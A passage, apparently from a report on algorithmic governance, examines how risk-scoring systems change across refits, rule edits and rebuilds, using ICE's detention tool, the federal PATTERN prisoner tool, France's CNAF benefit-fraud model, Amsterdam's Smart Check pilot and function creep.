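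Training on all past data is not a safe rule either. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,307,789 students at 23 US community colleges to predict who would return after the first year. They tested every model on students who entered in 2021 and added older and older years to the training data, back to 2010. At some colleges accuracy hardly changed, at others it improved modestly, and at the rest it rose and then fell.

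The more unevenly the link between students' records and their outcomes had changed across groups, the larger the accuracy gap between those groups. Differences in how much each group's characteristics had changed had no detectable effect. In a simulation where the link changed for only one group, adding older data made predictions worse for that group and better for the other.

The effect is starker in detectors of fake images, which have to deal with new image generators all the time. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 11 generators in order of release. Accuracy stayed close to 99% when they retrained on all images so far, but training only on the newest generator had reduced average accuracy to 46.6% by the fifth generator.

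On images from the first generator, the accuracy gap between skin-tone groups began at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. After all 11 rounds, it was 0.06 when the system was trained on all the data and 0.41 when it was trained on only the newest. SOYO, a method meant to learn new material without forgetting the old, kept average accuracy at about 93%, but its skin-tone gap reached 0.55. Its gap between men and women was only 0.01. SOYO matched darker faces to the right stored settings less often than lighter ones, although the data contained more darker faces, so a small share of the training data doesn't fully explain which groups did worse.

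Nobody used the models in these four studies to make decisions. Davis, Bilionis, Yao and their colleagues replayed old records, and Das and colleagues used benchmark images. The data contained the outcome for every case, whatever the model predicted, and no one could leave because of a bad prediction. These studies therefore show what changing data and retraining can do, but leave out the feedback loops that Hashimoto and Zhang analysed. A live system has both changing data and feedback loops, and their combined effect could be worse or milder than either alone. There is much less evidence from live systems. One example is property valuation in Cook County, Illinois, where *Fairness Drift* (2026) attributes changes between refits in whose property is over-valued to changes in the market.

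### What to check at each refit

An operator should first look at what triggers a refit. In the surgical study, the trigger was calibration across all patients, and women made up 9% of cases. If accuracy for women fell by ten percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by less than one, and an alarm on the overall figure might never go off. Separate alarms for each group would help, although small groups will produce more false alarms. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) also warns that a test that gives more definite verdicts may give more wrong ones.

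The operator can next check the training data by recording, for each refit, the period covered, the number of cases from each group, and how each case's outcome became known. If group B's share of the training data keeps falling while its share of claimants doesn't, earlier decisions are probably the reason. The fake-image study suggests that counting cases isn't enough, so the operator should also run the frozen model and the new one on the same recent cases and see whose place in the ranking changes.

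Random checks are the most direct remedy for selective outcomes, but they reduce expected recovery. If the agency that ranks by expected recovery uses 50 of its 1,000 checks on files drawn at random, it gives up at most €25,000 of the €560,000 it expects to recover. About 45 of the 50 checks will find nothing, and only about ten will fall on group B, so the agency would need several years to learn much about that group.

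Finally, the operator needs to know whether retraining reapplies each fairness constraint. Deho and colleagues (2024) found in *Is it Still Fair?* that models built to be fair can lose much of that fairness when the data drift. Reapplying a correction can help. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that, in a credit-scoring test with a simulated recession, recalibrating the model for each group cut the average difference in selection rates between groups by 2.6 percentage points without making the model worse at ranking applicants.

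A refit can drop a constraint, as happened when a contractor left the €60 penalty out of the agency's training script. It can also keep a constraint in a form that no longer matches the policy. The agency's policy limits needless checks on group B to 150. When three in four checks found nothing, that limit allowed 200 files, so a programmer might have written "200 files" into the code. If a better model later cuts the share of needless checks to 60%, the policy allows 250 files, but the code still stops at 200. The agency would then make only 120 needless checks on group B and miss recoveries that its policy allows. To catch this, someone has to recalculate the number from the policy at every refit, rather than just confirm that the old line is still in the script.

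## Checking edits to risk levels, cut-points and recommendations

An operator can also change a system's priorities without refitting it. Many public systems use points tables. Staff enter facts about a person, the software adds up the points, and a grid turns the total into a recommendation. Someone can edit the points, the cut-points or the grid in an afternoon. The public records of two such systems in the United States are detailed enough to trace these edits. Immigration officers use one to decide whom to detain, and the federal prison service uses the other to decide who can earn extra time off a sentence.

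### A points table for detention

Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment on most of the people they arrest for possible deportation, at least 350,000 a year. The tool's stated purpose was to tie detention to the risk that a person would flee or endanger the public. Officials also promised that it would make decisions more uniform and keep vulnerable people, such as those who were pregnant or seriously ill, out of detention.

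In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's rules from documents they obtained only after suing the government. The documents show 19 versions, with major changes in January 2014 and February 2015.

The tool adds up public safety points, mostly for criminal history. It separately adds up flight points and subtracts points for ties such as family and a settled address. Cut-points sort each total into low, medium or high risk.

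| Risk level begins at | July 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety, medium | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Public safety, high | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight, medium | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Flight, high | 2 | 3 | 9 |

A grid then turns each pair of levels into a recommendation. "Bond" means the person can leave detention by paying a deposit, and "no bond" means detention without that option. "Supervisor" means the tool makes no recommendation and leaves the choice to a supervisor. Separate rules apply to people whom the law requires to be detained.

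| Public safety risk | Flight risk | July 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
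| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

A supervisor makes the final decision in every case. Supervisors who override a recommendation must write down why, but they don't have to explain their choice when the tool leaves the decision to them.

### Edits that followed the overrides

In early 2013 the tool recommended release for only 0.8% of people and left another 20% to supervisors. Supervisors released 10% and detained 76% without bond. They also detained 63% of the people whom officers had identified as vulnerable and whom the law didn't require ICE to hold.

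Supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. The most common reason was expedited removal, a procedure for deporting people without a hearing. The tool recommended bond in these cases and supervisors refused it. The second most common reason was drunk driving, for which some field offices never offered bond. ICE had told supervisors that the tool did not replace local policy, so they could keep following that policy.

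ICE then changed the tool to fit these decisions. By August 2013, ICE had made detention without bond the automatic recommendation in expedited removal cases. A memo on the January 2014 edits said they would bring the tool closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" of its users and reduce overrides.

Some of the 2014 edits made the tool more lenient. ICE subtracted more points for several family and community ties, and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. But it mostly became stricter for people with criminal records. ICE raised the score for possession of drugs other than marijuana from 2 points to 4, and lowered the top of the low band from 4 to 3. Neither edit alone would have moved someone with a single recent possession conviction out of the low band, but together they did, so a reviewer who tested each edit separately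 would have missed the change.

Evans and Koulish stress that ICE based these edits on supervisors' decisions and had no evidence that people the tool rated low-risk had later committed crimes. When they asked for any documents validating the choice of risk factors, ICE supplied none. The process resembles the feedback loops in retraining, except that officials copied past decisions into the rules by hand.

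In February 2015, ICE rewrote the flight score to match the Obama administration's new deportation priorities, which included recent arrivals. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points. The community ties that the tool still counted could subtract at most 6, which left 8, the top of the medium band. ICE also deleted the points for having previously evaded a deportation order or broken the terms of a bond, and stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone.

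Evans and Koulish conclude that the tool had stopped measuring risk and had become a way to detain whoever was a priority for deportation. Their case is strongest for the flight score, since it's hard to see how ignoring whether someone had fled before could improve a measure of flight risk. The evidence on public safety is less clear. A drunk-driving charge added 7 points to the score used to recommend detention, as many as a murder charge, but far fewer to the score used to set the security level of that detention. Evans and Koulish take this as a sign that the designers knew 7 points overstated the danger. But the designers may have believed both scores were right, because someone who is dangerous when driving drunk may not be dangerous in detention.

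### The same people under each version

Running the same people through each set of rules shows the combined effect of the edits. The three people below are invented. Each has a child who is a US citizen, has lived with family at one address for years, and has a lawyer. None faces mandatory detention, and officers have recorded no history of drug use for any of them.

| Person | July 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
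|---|---|---|---|
| Entered without permission in 2005; arrested for a traffic offence, with one earlier traffic conviction three years ago | Release | Supervisor | Release |
| Entered without permission in 2014; no criminal record | Release | Release | Supervisor |
| Overstayed a visa; arrested for drug possession | Release | Supervisor | No bond |

The tool treated the traffic offender more strictly in 2014, because 4 points no longer counted as low, and more leniently in 2015, when ICE stopped giving points for most traffic offences. It treated the visa overstayer more strictly both times. No single statement about whether the tool got stricter would be right for everyone, so an operator should keep a varied set of test cases and run them through every version.

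### Why a falling override rate proves little

Overrides became rarer after 2013. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) covers 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016. In the year after the November 2012 election, the share of recommendations that officers disputed fell from 30% to just over 15%. The same numbered version was in use throughout, so Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have grown used to it. But ICE also changed the rule on expedited removal, the main cause of overrides, during this period, so that edit may explain part of the fall.

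An edit can reduce overrides without changing any decisions. Suppose the benefits agency's staff override 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations, and 80 of those overrides are in one group of 200 files. If the agency relabels those 200 files "officer to decide", the override rate drops from 10% to 2.5% (20 in 800), though staff treat every file as before. ICE did something similar in January 2014 when, for people with a low public safety risk and a high flight risk, it replaced the bond recommendation with "supervisor". Supervisors could keep detaining these people without bond and no longer had to give a reason.

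Officers disputed the tool's low-risk ratings more often than its high-risk ones. Under the version in use after the 2012 election, they disputed 33% of cases rated a low risk to public safety and 18% of those rated a high risk. Under the version in use from May 2015, they disputed 20% of the low-risk cases and only 2% of the high-risk ones.

Staff behavior can also change while the rules stay fixed. As the 2016 election approached, officers' disagreement with the tool rose from about 4% to almost 14% under a single version. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September 2016. Koulish and Calvo found that officers disputed an average of 26% of low-risk ratings over 44 days around that date. They disputed 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. Two days of data are limited evidence, and some officers may have been using the comment box to protest. Still,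 an operator that edits its tool to match current overrides may be building in a temporary mood.

### Removing release as an option

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

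*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect of this change by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. The people ICE arrested in early June were probably much like those it arrested in late May, so a sudden shift in decisions on the date of the change most likely comes from the software. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

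Officers overrode the tool's detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though it was now recommending detention for people whom it would earlier have recommended releasing. When an officer did order a release, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule the decision.

Even before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected its detention recommendations. A tool like this is much more effective at getting people detained than released. Hausman suggests that rank may matter, because judges who set bail are independent and override risk tools in both directions, while ICE officers answer to the supervisors who review their decisions.

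The study has two main limits. ICE changed the flight scores at the same time as the recommendations, and Hausman can't separate their effects. Removing the word "release" may therefore account for only part of the fall. The data also lack demographic details, so they can't show whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

The result shows that a small edit can greatly change a system's priorities in practice. About half of the releases stopped when ICE changed what appeared on thousands of officers' screens, and it didn't have to persuade the officers to value release less.

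### A prison tool with yearly reviews

The federal Bureau of Prisons scores prisoners with a tool called PATTERN, which estimates how likely each is to return to custody or be arrested again within three years of release. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to review the tool every year and publish the results. The reviews must cover the tool's accuracy and its racial and ethnic neutrality, and the department must reduce any disparities as far as possible. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the fourth of these reviews.

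PATTERN has separate points tables for men and women, with one table for any recidivism and one for violent recidivism in each case. Cut-points sort the totals into minimum, low, medium and high risk. The cut-point between low and medium matters most because it affects how quickly prisoners can earn early release. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk on both of their tables can earn 5 days more. On the men's general table, the low band ends at 39 points. Being under 26 adds 35 points and a short criminal record adds 8, so a young man can miss the extra credit with these 43 points alone, unless he earns deductions for things like completed courses.

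The Bureau first assessed everyone in its custody with version 1.2. The first yearly review, in January 2021, found errors in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the items. The Bureau corrected the mistakes on its forms but did not change the weights. The department then rebuilt the tool as version 1.3, using the same method with corrected data, and adopted it in April 2022. That month the attorney general also changed the cut-points on both general tables.

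The National Institute of Justice reports that the new cut-points reduced the tool's racial impact. The same score still means different things for different groups, a separate problem that the rebuilding neither worsened nor solved. Tests on the original data for version 1.2 had given much the same result.

### Unequal consequences and unequal prediction

The 2024 review covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. PATTERN was not used until January 2020, so the reviewers worked out what each person would have scored. The tool ranked people by risk fairly well. When one person in a pair was later rearrested or returned to custody and the other wasn't, the first had the higher score about 75 to 78% of the time, depending on the table.

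These are the results for Black and white men on the general table, with recidivism rates calculated from the review's counts:

| Level | Points | Share of Black men | Share of white men | Recidivism, Black men | Recidivism, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 3.9% | 19.8% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 37.0% | 42.2% | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 29.0% | 19.2% | 55.3% | 63.1% |
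| High | 55 to 109 | 30.1% | 18.8% | 75.6% | 80.4% |

About 59% of Black men and 38% of white men fall in the medium and high bands, where they can't earn the extra credit, which is an unequal impact. The last two columns show unequal prediction, a failure of calibration, because Black men at every level had a lower recidivism rate than white men at the same level. Comparing men with the same score, the reviewers put the difference at 6.6 percentage points, larger than in the previous review.

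Moving a cut-point can shrink the first gap without changing the second. Suppose the department let men in the medium band earn the extra credit too, and set aside the separate table for violence. The share shut out would fall to 30% of Black men and 19% of white men, cutting the gap from 21 points to 11. But every man would keep his old score, and a Black man with 45 points would still be less likely to be arrested again than a white man with 45.

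The move would also raise the recidivism rate among men who qualify for the extra credit from 27% to 37%. The department would be accepting more risk to the public in return for more even access to early release, which is a change in its priorities even though the model stayed the same.

If recidivism rates really differ between groups, even a calibrated tool will tend to place a larger share of the group with the higher rate in the high band.

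Correcting the predictions would require changing the scores themselves, and no single adjustment would work because the errors differ between tables and groups. The general table overstates risk for Black men compared with white men, but the violence table understates it by 4.9 points. Native American men have a general recidivism rate 12.5 points higher than white men with the same score. One possible cause is that the target label counts arrests, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. In September 2023 the Bureau announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions. A tool trained on convictions might treat groups more evenly, but it would predict conviction rather than arrest.

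### What to compare between versions

The simplest check, which needs no case data, is to list every output each version can give and count the combinations of risk levels that lead to it. Across three versions of ICE's grid, the number of combinations that led to detention without bond rose from none to two to five out of nine, while the number that led to bond fell from five to two to none. The operator should then count how many real people fall into each combination, because some combinations cover far more people than others. It should treat the disappearance of an output as a policy change, even if the release notes describe it differently.

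The effect of changing a cut-point depends on the points it applies to. In February 2015 ICE raised the start of the high flight-risk band from 3 to 9, but recent entry carried 14 points, enough on its own to reach the high band, so the higher cut-point did not necessarily make the tool more lenient. Reviewers can avoid misreading such a change by running the frozen and new versions on the same cases, as after a refit, provided that many of those cases score near the cut-points.

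Definitions of the inputs need the same attention. PATTERN's developers gave a deduction to prisoners enrolled in a high school equivalency course, and the yearly reviewers do the same. The Bureau also gives it to prisoners on the waiting list. The deduction is 3 points on the women's general table, so a woman on the waiting list with 39 to 41 points before any deduction is rated medium risk by the reviewers and low risk by the Bureau. The reviewers have therefore been validating a slightly different tool from the one the Bureau uses.

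The operator's record of override rules should also include any required approvals. ICE's 2015 rules, for example, required a supervisor to get a field office director's approval to detain someone solely for overstaying a visa. Override rates can be compared across versions only if these rules and the list of outputs have stayed the same. If either has changed, the operator can compare final decisions for the same kinds of case.

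Each edit also needs a dated reason and the evidence for it. If the reason is that staff keep overriding the tool, the operator still has to find out whether the staff or the tool was right. ICE couldn't observe what detained people would have done if released, but it could have checked how many of the people it did release, at each risk level, missed a hearing or committed a crime.

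## Comparing rebuilt versions of the same system

Rebuilding a model is probably an operator's best chance to change the system's original priorities, because the operator chooses the data and variables again and can also reconsider the target label. France's family benefits agency has replaced its model three times since 2010, but every version has predicted overpayments. Amsterdam set out to build a fair model, found and corrected a bias, and then found a different one in live use.

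### Four French models

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees the local offices that pay family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million French households. Every month its software gives each household a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means a higher estimated risk of overpayment (Amnesty International, 2024). Local offices list the households with the highest scores first, and inspectors choose whom to check from the list.

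According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the scores led to 166,000 checks in 2024. That is under 1% of all the agency's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with data from other bodies. But the scores prompted 46% of home visits, in which an inspector can go through a family's papers and question the neighbours.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained and published the code of the first two versions. The table combines the group's findings with CNAF's documents and the filings in a court case between the two.

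| | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2010 to 2014 | From 2014 until 2018 or 2019 | Late 2019 to January 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Target label | Overpayments | Overpayments | At least €600 overpaid, over at least six months | Same as 2018 |
| Training data | Over 1,000 facts per claimant | Unclear | Cases from October 2015 to March 2017 | 12,000 randomly chosen files, October 2021 to March 2023 |
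| Variables | A few dozen | Include recent separation and children's ages | Undisclosed as of January 2026 | 17 for months before a 2025 reform, 11 for months after |
| Stated aim | Better targeting of checks, with typical fraud in mind | No new aim known | Finding errors and inconsistencies that risk an overpayment | Finding files at risk of large overpayments, caused by error more than fraud |
| Single parents' share of the top 5% of scores | Unclear | Unclear | 43% | 43% before the reform, 40% after |

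The tool's stated aim has changed more than the label used to train the model. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* argues that officials justified the tool as a way to fight fraud but trained it on overpayments, which mostly come from mistakes. CNAF now says much the same about the cause of overpayments. Only 7% of the checks prompted by scores in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. So the agency seems to have changed its stated priority to match the one already built into the model.

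### Why the label stayed

The 2026 model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 in total over at least six months. The six-month condition keeps staff from checking files that would have been corrected anyway.

The label gives no weight to underpayments, although these make up a quarter of the money that checks put right. When members of the ethics committee that CNAF set up in March 2025 asked why, the agency replied that 90% of underpayments are corrected within two years without a targeted check, compared with only 40% of overpayments. This is a reasonable case for looking harder for overpayments, but it doesn't settle how much a missed underpayment should count.

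CNAF reviewed some alternatives before keeping the old label. Its descriptive statistics didn't point to a better threshold than €600. But CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records that the agency couldn't say how a threshold of, for example, €1,000 would change the results for different groups. To find out, it would have had to select the variables again and build another complete model, which it considered disproportionate work. CNAF was already building a new model at the time, so it seems unlikely to test a second label at any other point. A label can therefore last for years simply because testing an alternative takes too much work.

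The €600 figure has stayed the same while benefits have risen with inflation since 2018, so it is now a smaller overpayment in real terms. CNAF therefore expects the label to cover more households than before.

### What the new model leaves out

CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if benefit law could explain its link to overpayments. It rejected the claimant's sex and address on this test. It also excluded nationality because it considered the information too sensitive, even though the law sets special conditions for foreign claimants. The agency left out past checks, disputes and most data on behaviour, such as how often people phone or log in. Earlier versions had counted things like a claimant's emails.

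Disability benefits passed the legal test but were later dropped because they did little to improve the predictions. Children's ages, income and the amount of benefit received stayed in. CNAF says it can't avoid using the last two, since most of the benefits at risk depend on income.

The new model's training data are a clear strength. Staff check 6,000 randomly chosen files each year, and the model was trained on two years of these checks, so earlier scores didn't affect which overpayments were in the data. CNAF will also keep the model fixed for several years to avoid feedback loops. But a fixed model can fall behind the law. The 2018 model was still in use after reforms to the in-work benefit in 2019, housing benefit in 2021 and income declarations in 2025.

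The new model has two parts because of that last reform. Most claimants of the in-work benefit and the minimum income benefit now receive income forms that the agency has already filled in from employers' data. One part scores the months before this change, and the other scores the months after it. The agency weights the two scores according to how many of the last 24 months each covers. The first part will have no weight in most of France by March 2027.

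CNAF publishes the effect of each variable as an *odds ratio*, which multiplies the odds of a large overpayment when other facts stay the same. One of the biggest, 2.9, applies to claimants who have lowered the pre-filled income on at least two forms, by more than €150 a month on average, if no specialist has verified the corrections. It raises a household's risk from the average of 18% to about 39%. CNAF acknowledges that this variable is an exception to its rule against behavioural data. It says that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, but claimants who were right to correct the form also get the higher score.

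At least one effect has barely changed since the 2014 version. Having a child over 19 at home had an odds ratio of 1.55 in that version, compared with 1.5 in the first part of the new model and 2.1 in the second. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the models contain different variables. CNAF says the effect exists because older children are more likely to have earnings that parents forget to declare, and because some benefits stop at 20 or 21.

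### The same households under two models

CNAF tested the new model against the old one between April and July 2025. *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) reports that the new model did better on both measures of efficiency. More of the files it selected contained a large, long-lasting overpayment, and the average overpayment per file was higher. The minutes don't give the size of either improvement.

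The agency also compared who got the highest scores and found little difference between the models for most groups. It suggested this was because the structure of French benefits had not changed much since 2018.

An internal CNAF study from October 2025 gives more detail. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Mémoire en réplique*, a filing for the organisations that are suing the agency, quotes these results for the 2018 model:

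| Households | Share of all claimants | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by scores, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| On the minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| On the in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| On the benefit for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| One foreign adult | 8% | 21% | 23% |
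| Two French adults | 29% | 16% | 17% |

The new model's results for single parents are the most useful because they help separate the effect of redesigning the model from the effect of the income reform. For months before the reform, single parents make up 43% of the top 5% of scores, the same as under the 2018 model, so the new variable list, which excludes sex, address and nationality, made no visible difference. For months after the reform, the share is 40%, though this is a projection from data collected before the reform. Making the forms easier to fill in therefore seems to have lowered single parents' share more than redesigning the model did.

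If that projection holds, the narrower gap is fairness drift under an unchanged label, as with the simpler claim form in the earlier example. An agency might also adopt a new label and find the same gap, if the same families have trouble with what each label measures. An unchanged gap is therefore weak evidence that the system's priority stayed the same.

In the random checks, 31% of single parents had a large, long overpayment, compared with 18% of all claimants, which implies about 16% of everyone else. If CNAF checked only the claimants who had such an overpayment, 27% of the checks would go to single parents, but they make up 43% of the top 5% in the 2018 model's ranking. They are about four times as likely as other households to be in that top 5%, although they are about twice as likely to have a large, long overpayment.

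This could happen even if the scores are well calibrated, because a ranking selects the households with the most warning signs at once. To check calibration, one would need to know whether checks on high-scoring single parents succeed as often as checks on other households with the same scores. CNAF's monitoring plan covers the overall success rate and the number of checks on each group, but not the success rate within each group, which seems to be the most important number missing from the plan.

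### How far down the list

The top 5% of scores is also the wrong group to compare if staff check far fewer households than that. In 2024 they checked a number equal to about 1.2% of all households. According to the ethics working group, staff check almost all households in the top 1% of scores. Single parents made up 49% of that top 1% under the 2018 model, and the working group expected them to make up about half under the new one.

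CNAF expects to do more of these checks, since pre-filled forms make many others unnecessary. It argues that going further down the list will spread the checks more evenly. This is true of the shares, but less reassuring for the families concerned:

| If CNAF checks | Single parents' share of checks | Single parents checked | Other households checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (138,000 households) | About 50% | About 3% of them | About 0.6% of them |
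| Top 5% (690,000 households) | 40 to 43% | About 13% of them | About 3.5% of them |

The last two columns follow from the agency's estimates. Single parents would receive a smaller share of the checks, but about four times as many of them would be checked. The gap between the two groups' chances of being checked would grow from roughly 2.5 percentage points to 9 or 10. To find out whether a rebuild has changed a fairness gap, an operator should therefore compare the versions at the same number of checks, using the number it plans to make.

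### The dispute in court

On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to withdraw the scoring system (case no. 498440).

CNAF argues that the scores serve a legitimate aim, paying people the right amount, and that with limited staff it can only do this by targeting its checks. It accepts that the model selects more people on low incomes than better-off people, but says the model selects fewer households with no income than random checks would, because these households have less to declare and so make fewer mistakes. The random checks partly support this. They found large, long-running overpayments in 15% of households with no income, about a quarter of those earning up to one and a half times the minimum wage, and 4% of those earning at least twice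 the minimum wage.

The agency also denies that the model penalises single parents directly. Nearly all of them fall into one category of the variable for adults' employment, and that category has an odds ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to their scores. This is a little misleading, because an odds ratio of 1 only means that CNAF chose the category as the baseline. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8, so a single parent's odds are 25% higher than theirs, all else being equal.

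The organisations argue that poorer families make more mistakes because the state has made their benefits complicated, and that it can't use that complexity to justify checking them more often. CNAF could instead select files at random, or have staff look for known patterns of serious fraud. In a later filing, *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argues that many of the 2026 variables discriminate directly, since they raise scores for things like receiving the minimum income benefit or having an older child. CNAF answers that it needs these facts to calculate what people are owed. The organisations reply that using a fact to pay someone is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. That seems right, but such uses are not necessarily all unlawful, because the law allows some differences in treatment that are necessary for a legitimate aim.

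France's rights defender, an independent public authority that deals with discrimination, sent the court its observations on 3 October 2025, before the new model came into use. It concluded that CNAF had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate means to its aims, or that there was no indirect discrimination. In the passage the organisations quote, the rights defender calls sound management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate objectives, and criticises the means and the lack of evidence. The organisations nevertheless say that it found no legitimate aim.

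CNAF told the court in January 2026 that the October 2025 study was not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination. The organisations point out that CNAF's own statistics department produced the study, using data on all claimants in 2024.

The rebuild complicated the case because the refusal that the organisations challenged concerned the 2018 model. On 30 January 2026 they added a fallback request, asking the court to end the system from 1 January 2026 because of the new model if it finds that the refusal was lawful at the time. Two days earlier, they had asked CNAF for the 2018 model's variables and odds ratios, which they still had not seen. Without these, nobody outside the agency can tell which sensitive variables the rebuild removed and which were already gone before it.

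The Syndicat des avocats de France wrote in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that written arguments would close at the end of January and that the organisations expected a public hearing in the spring. It isn't clear whether the court has ruled since.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to address discrimination in its welfare model before using it on anyone. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the attempt. The city wanted the model to flag new applications for social assistance that needed a closer look. Caseworkers already did this, and officials hoped the model would do it with fewer needless investigations and less prejudice.

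The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had applied before. It left out sex, nationality and age. It was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a score.

The city trained Smart Check on the results of past investigations and then tested it for bias. The test compared how often the model flagged people from different groups when their applications had nothing wrong with them. The model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this, because other facts about an applicant can be related to nationality.

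The team then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. To illustrate one standard way to do this, suppose the data contain 2,000 investigations of Dutch applicants, 40% of which found a problem, and 1,000 of other applicants, 55% of which did. The overall rate is 45%.

| Past case | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, problem found | 800 | 1.125 | 900 |
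| Dutch, nothing found | 1,200 | 0.917 | 1,100 |
| Not Dutch, problem found | 550 | 0.818 | 450 |
| Not Dutch, nothing found | 450 | 1.222 | 550 |

After reweighting, the rate is 45% in both groups, so the model is less likely to raise the scores of people who resemble the non-Dutch applicants in the old files. In Amsterdam's tests on past cases, reweighting largely removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

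In 2023 the city ran a live pilot of Smart Check on about 1,600 applications. The bias came back in a different form, with the system now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men.

The reversal has several plausible causes, and the pilot was too small to distinguish between them. The old files covered people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot covered new applicants. If nationality and problems were less closely related among the new applicants, weights that were right for the old files would overcorrect and make Dutch applicants' scores too high. Weights chosen to balance nationality also don't protect women, and they can shift errors onto other groups as the model adjusts.

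Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women whose applications had no problems, and the model's true rate of false flags was 20% for both groups. The observed rates would still differ by more than four percentage points about one time in 20. The real groups were smaller because some applications did have problems, so chance could produce larger gaps.

The city ended the project in November 2023. Smart Check had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers, and officials were no longer confident that it was fair. It's hard to say which reason mattered more, because the city might have tried again if the model had saved a lot of money.

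Amsterdam kept fairness as its stated priority from the first design to the cancellation, but the results for each group changed along the way. The city arguably upheld that priority by giving up the model. A study of systems still in use would miss this case, because a cancelled system leaves no later versions to compare.

Amsterdam learned of the reversal only because it measured false flags for each group on live applications. CNAF's reported comparison of its old and new models covered which households get high scores. In those figures, a high-scoring single parent with a correct file counts the same as one who has been overpaid by thousands of euros. CNAF left the full evaluation under real conditions until after the launch.

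## Checking a model or score reused for a new purpose

CNAF and Amsterdam each chose the training data, variables and target label for their own models. An organisation that reuses someone else's model or score skips some of those choices, and takes on priorities that it may never have discussed. What it inherits depends on how it reuses the system:

| Kind of reuse | Example | What the new user inherits |
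|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing score to a new decision | A lender buys a benefits agency's overpayment score | The target label, the ranking and often the cut-points |
| Building a new model on an old one | A city adapts a public language model to sort complaints | Whatever the old model learned that the new training doesn't overwrite |
| Renting a model | An investment fund sends startup pitches to a provider's model | The model's present behaviour, and any change the provider makes later |

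### An old score with a new action

Critics often call the spread of a system beyond its first purpose *function creep*. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is properly for, which makes the change open to dispute. The system ends up doing a different job, but each step looks like more of the same, so nobody debates it. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that this makes function creep sound like an exception, and argues that algorithmic systems normally work this way because easy repurposing is one of their core features. If so, an operator should expect reuse and list the permitted uses in the launch record.

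A US credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a debt. Many US car insurers also use credit records, but mostly through separate scores that companies fit to past insurance claims. Because these scores use the same records to predict a different outcome, a driver who has never had an accident can pay more after missing card payments. US employers who check applicants' credit usually get a report with no score, and judge for themselves what a missed payment implies about a future employee. Insurers have evidence that the records predict claims, but employers may have no evidence that they predict anything about the job.

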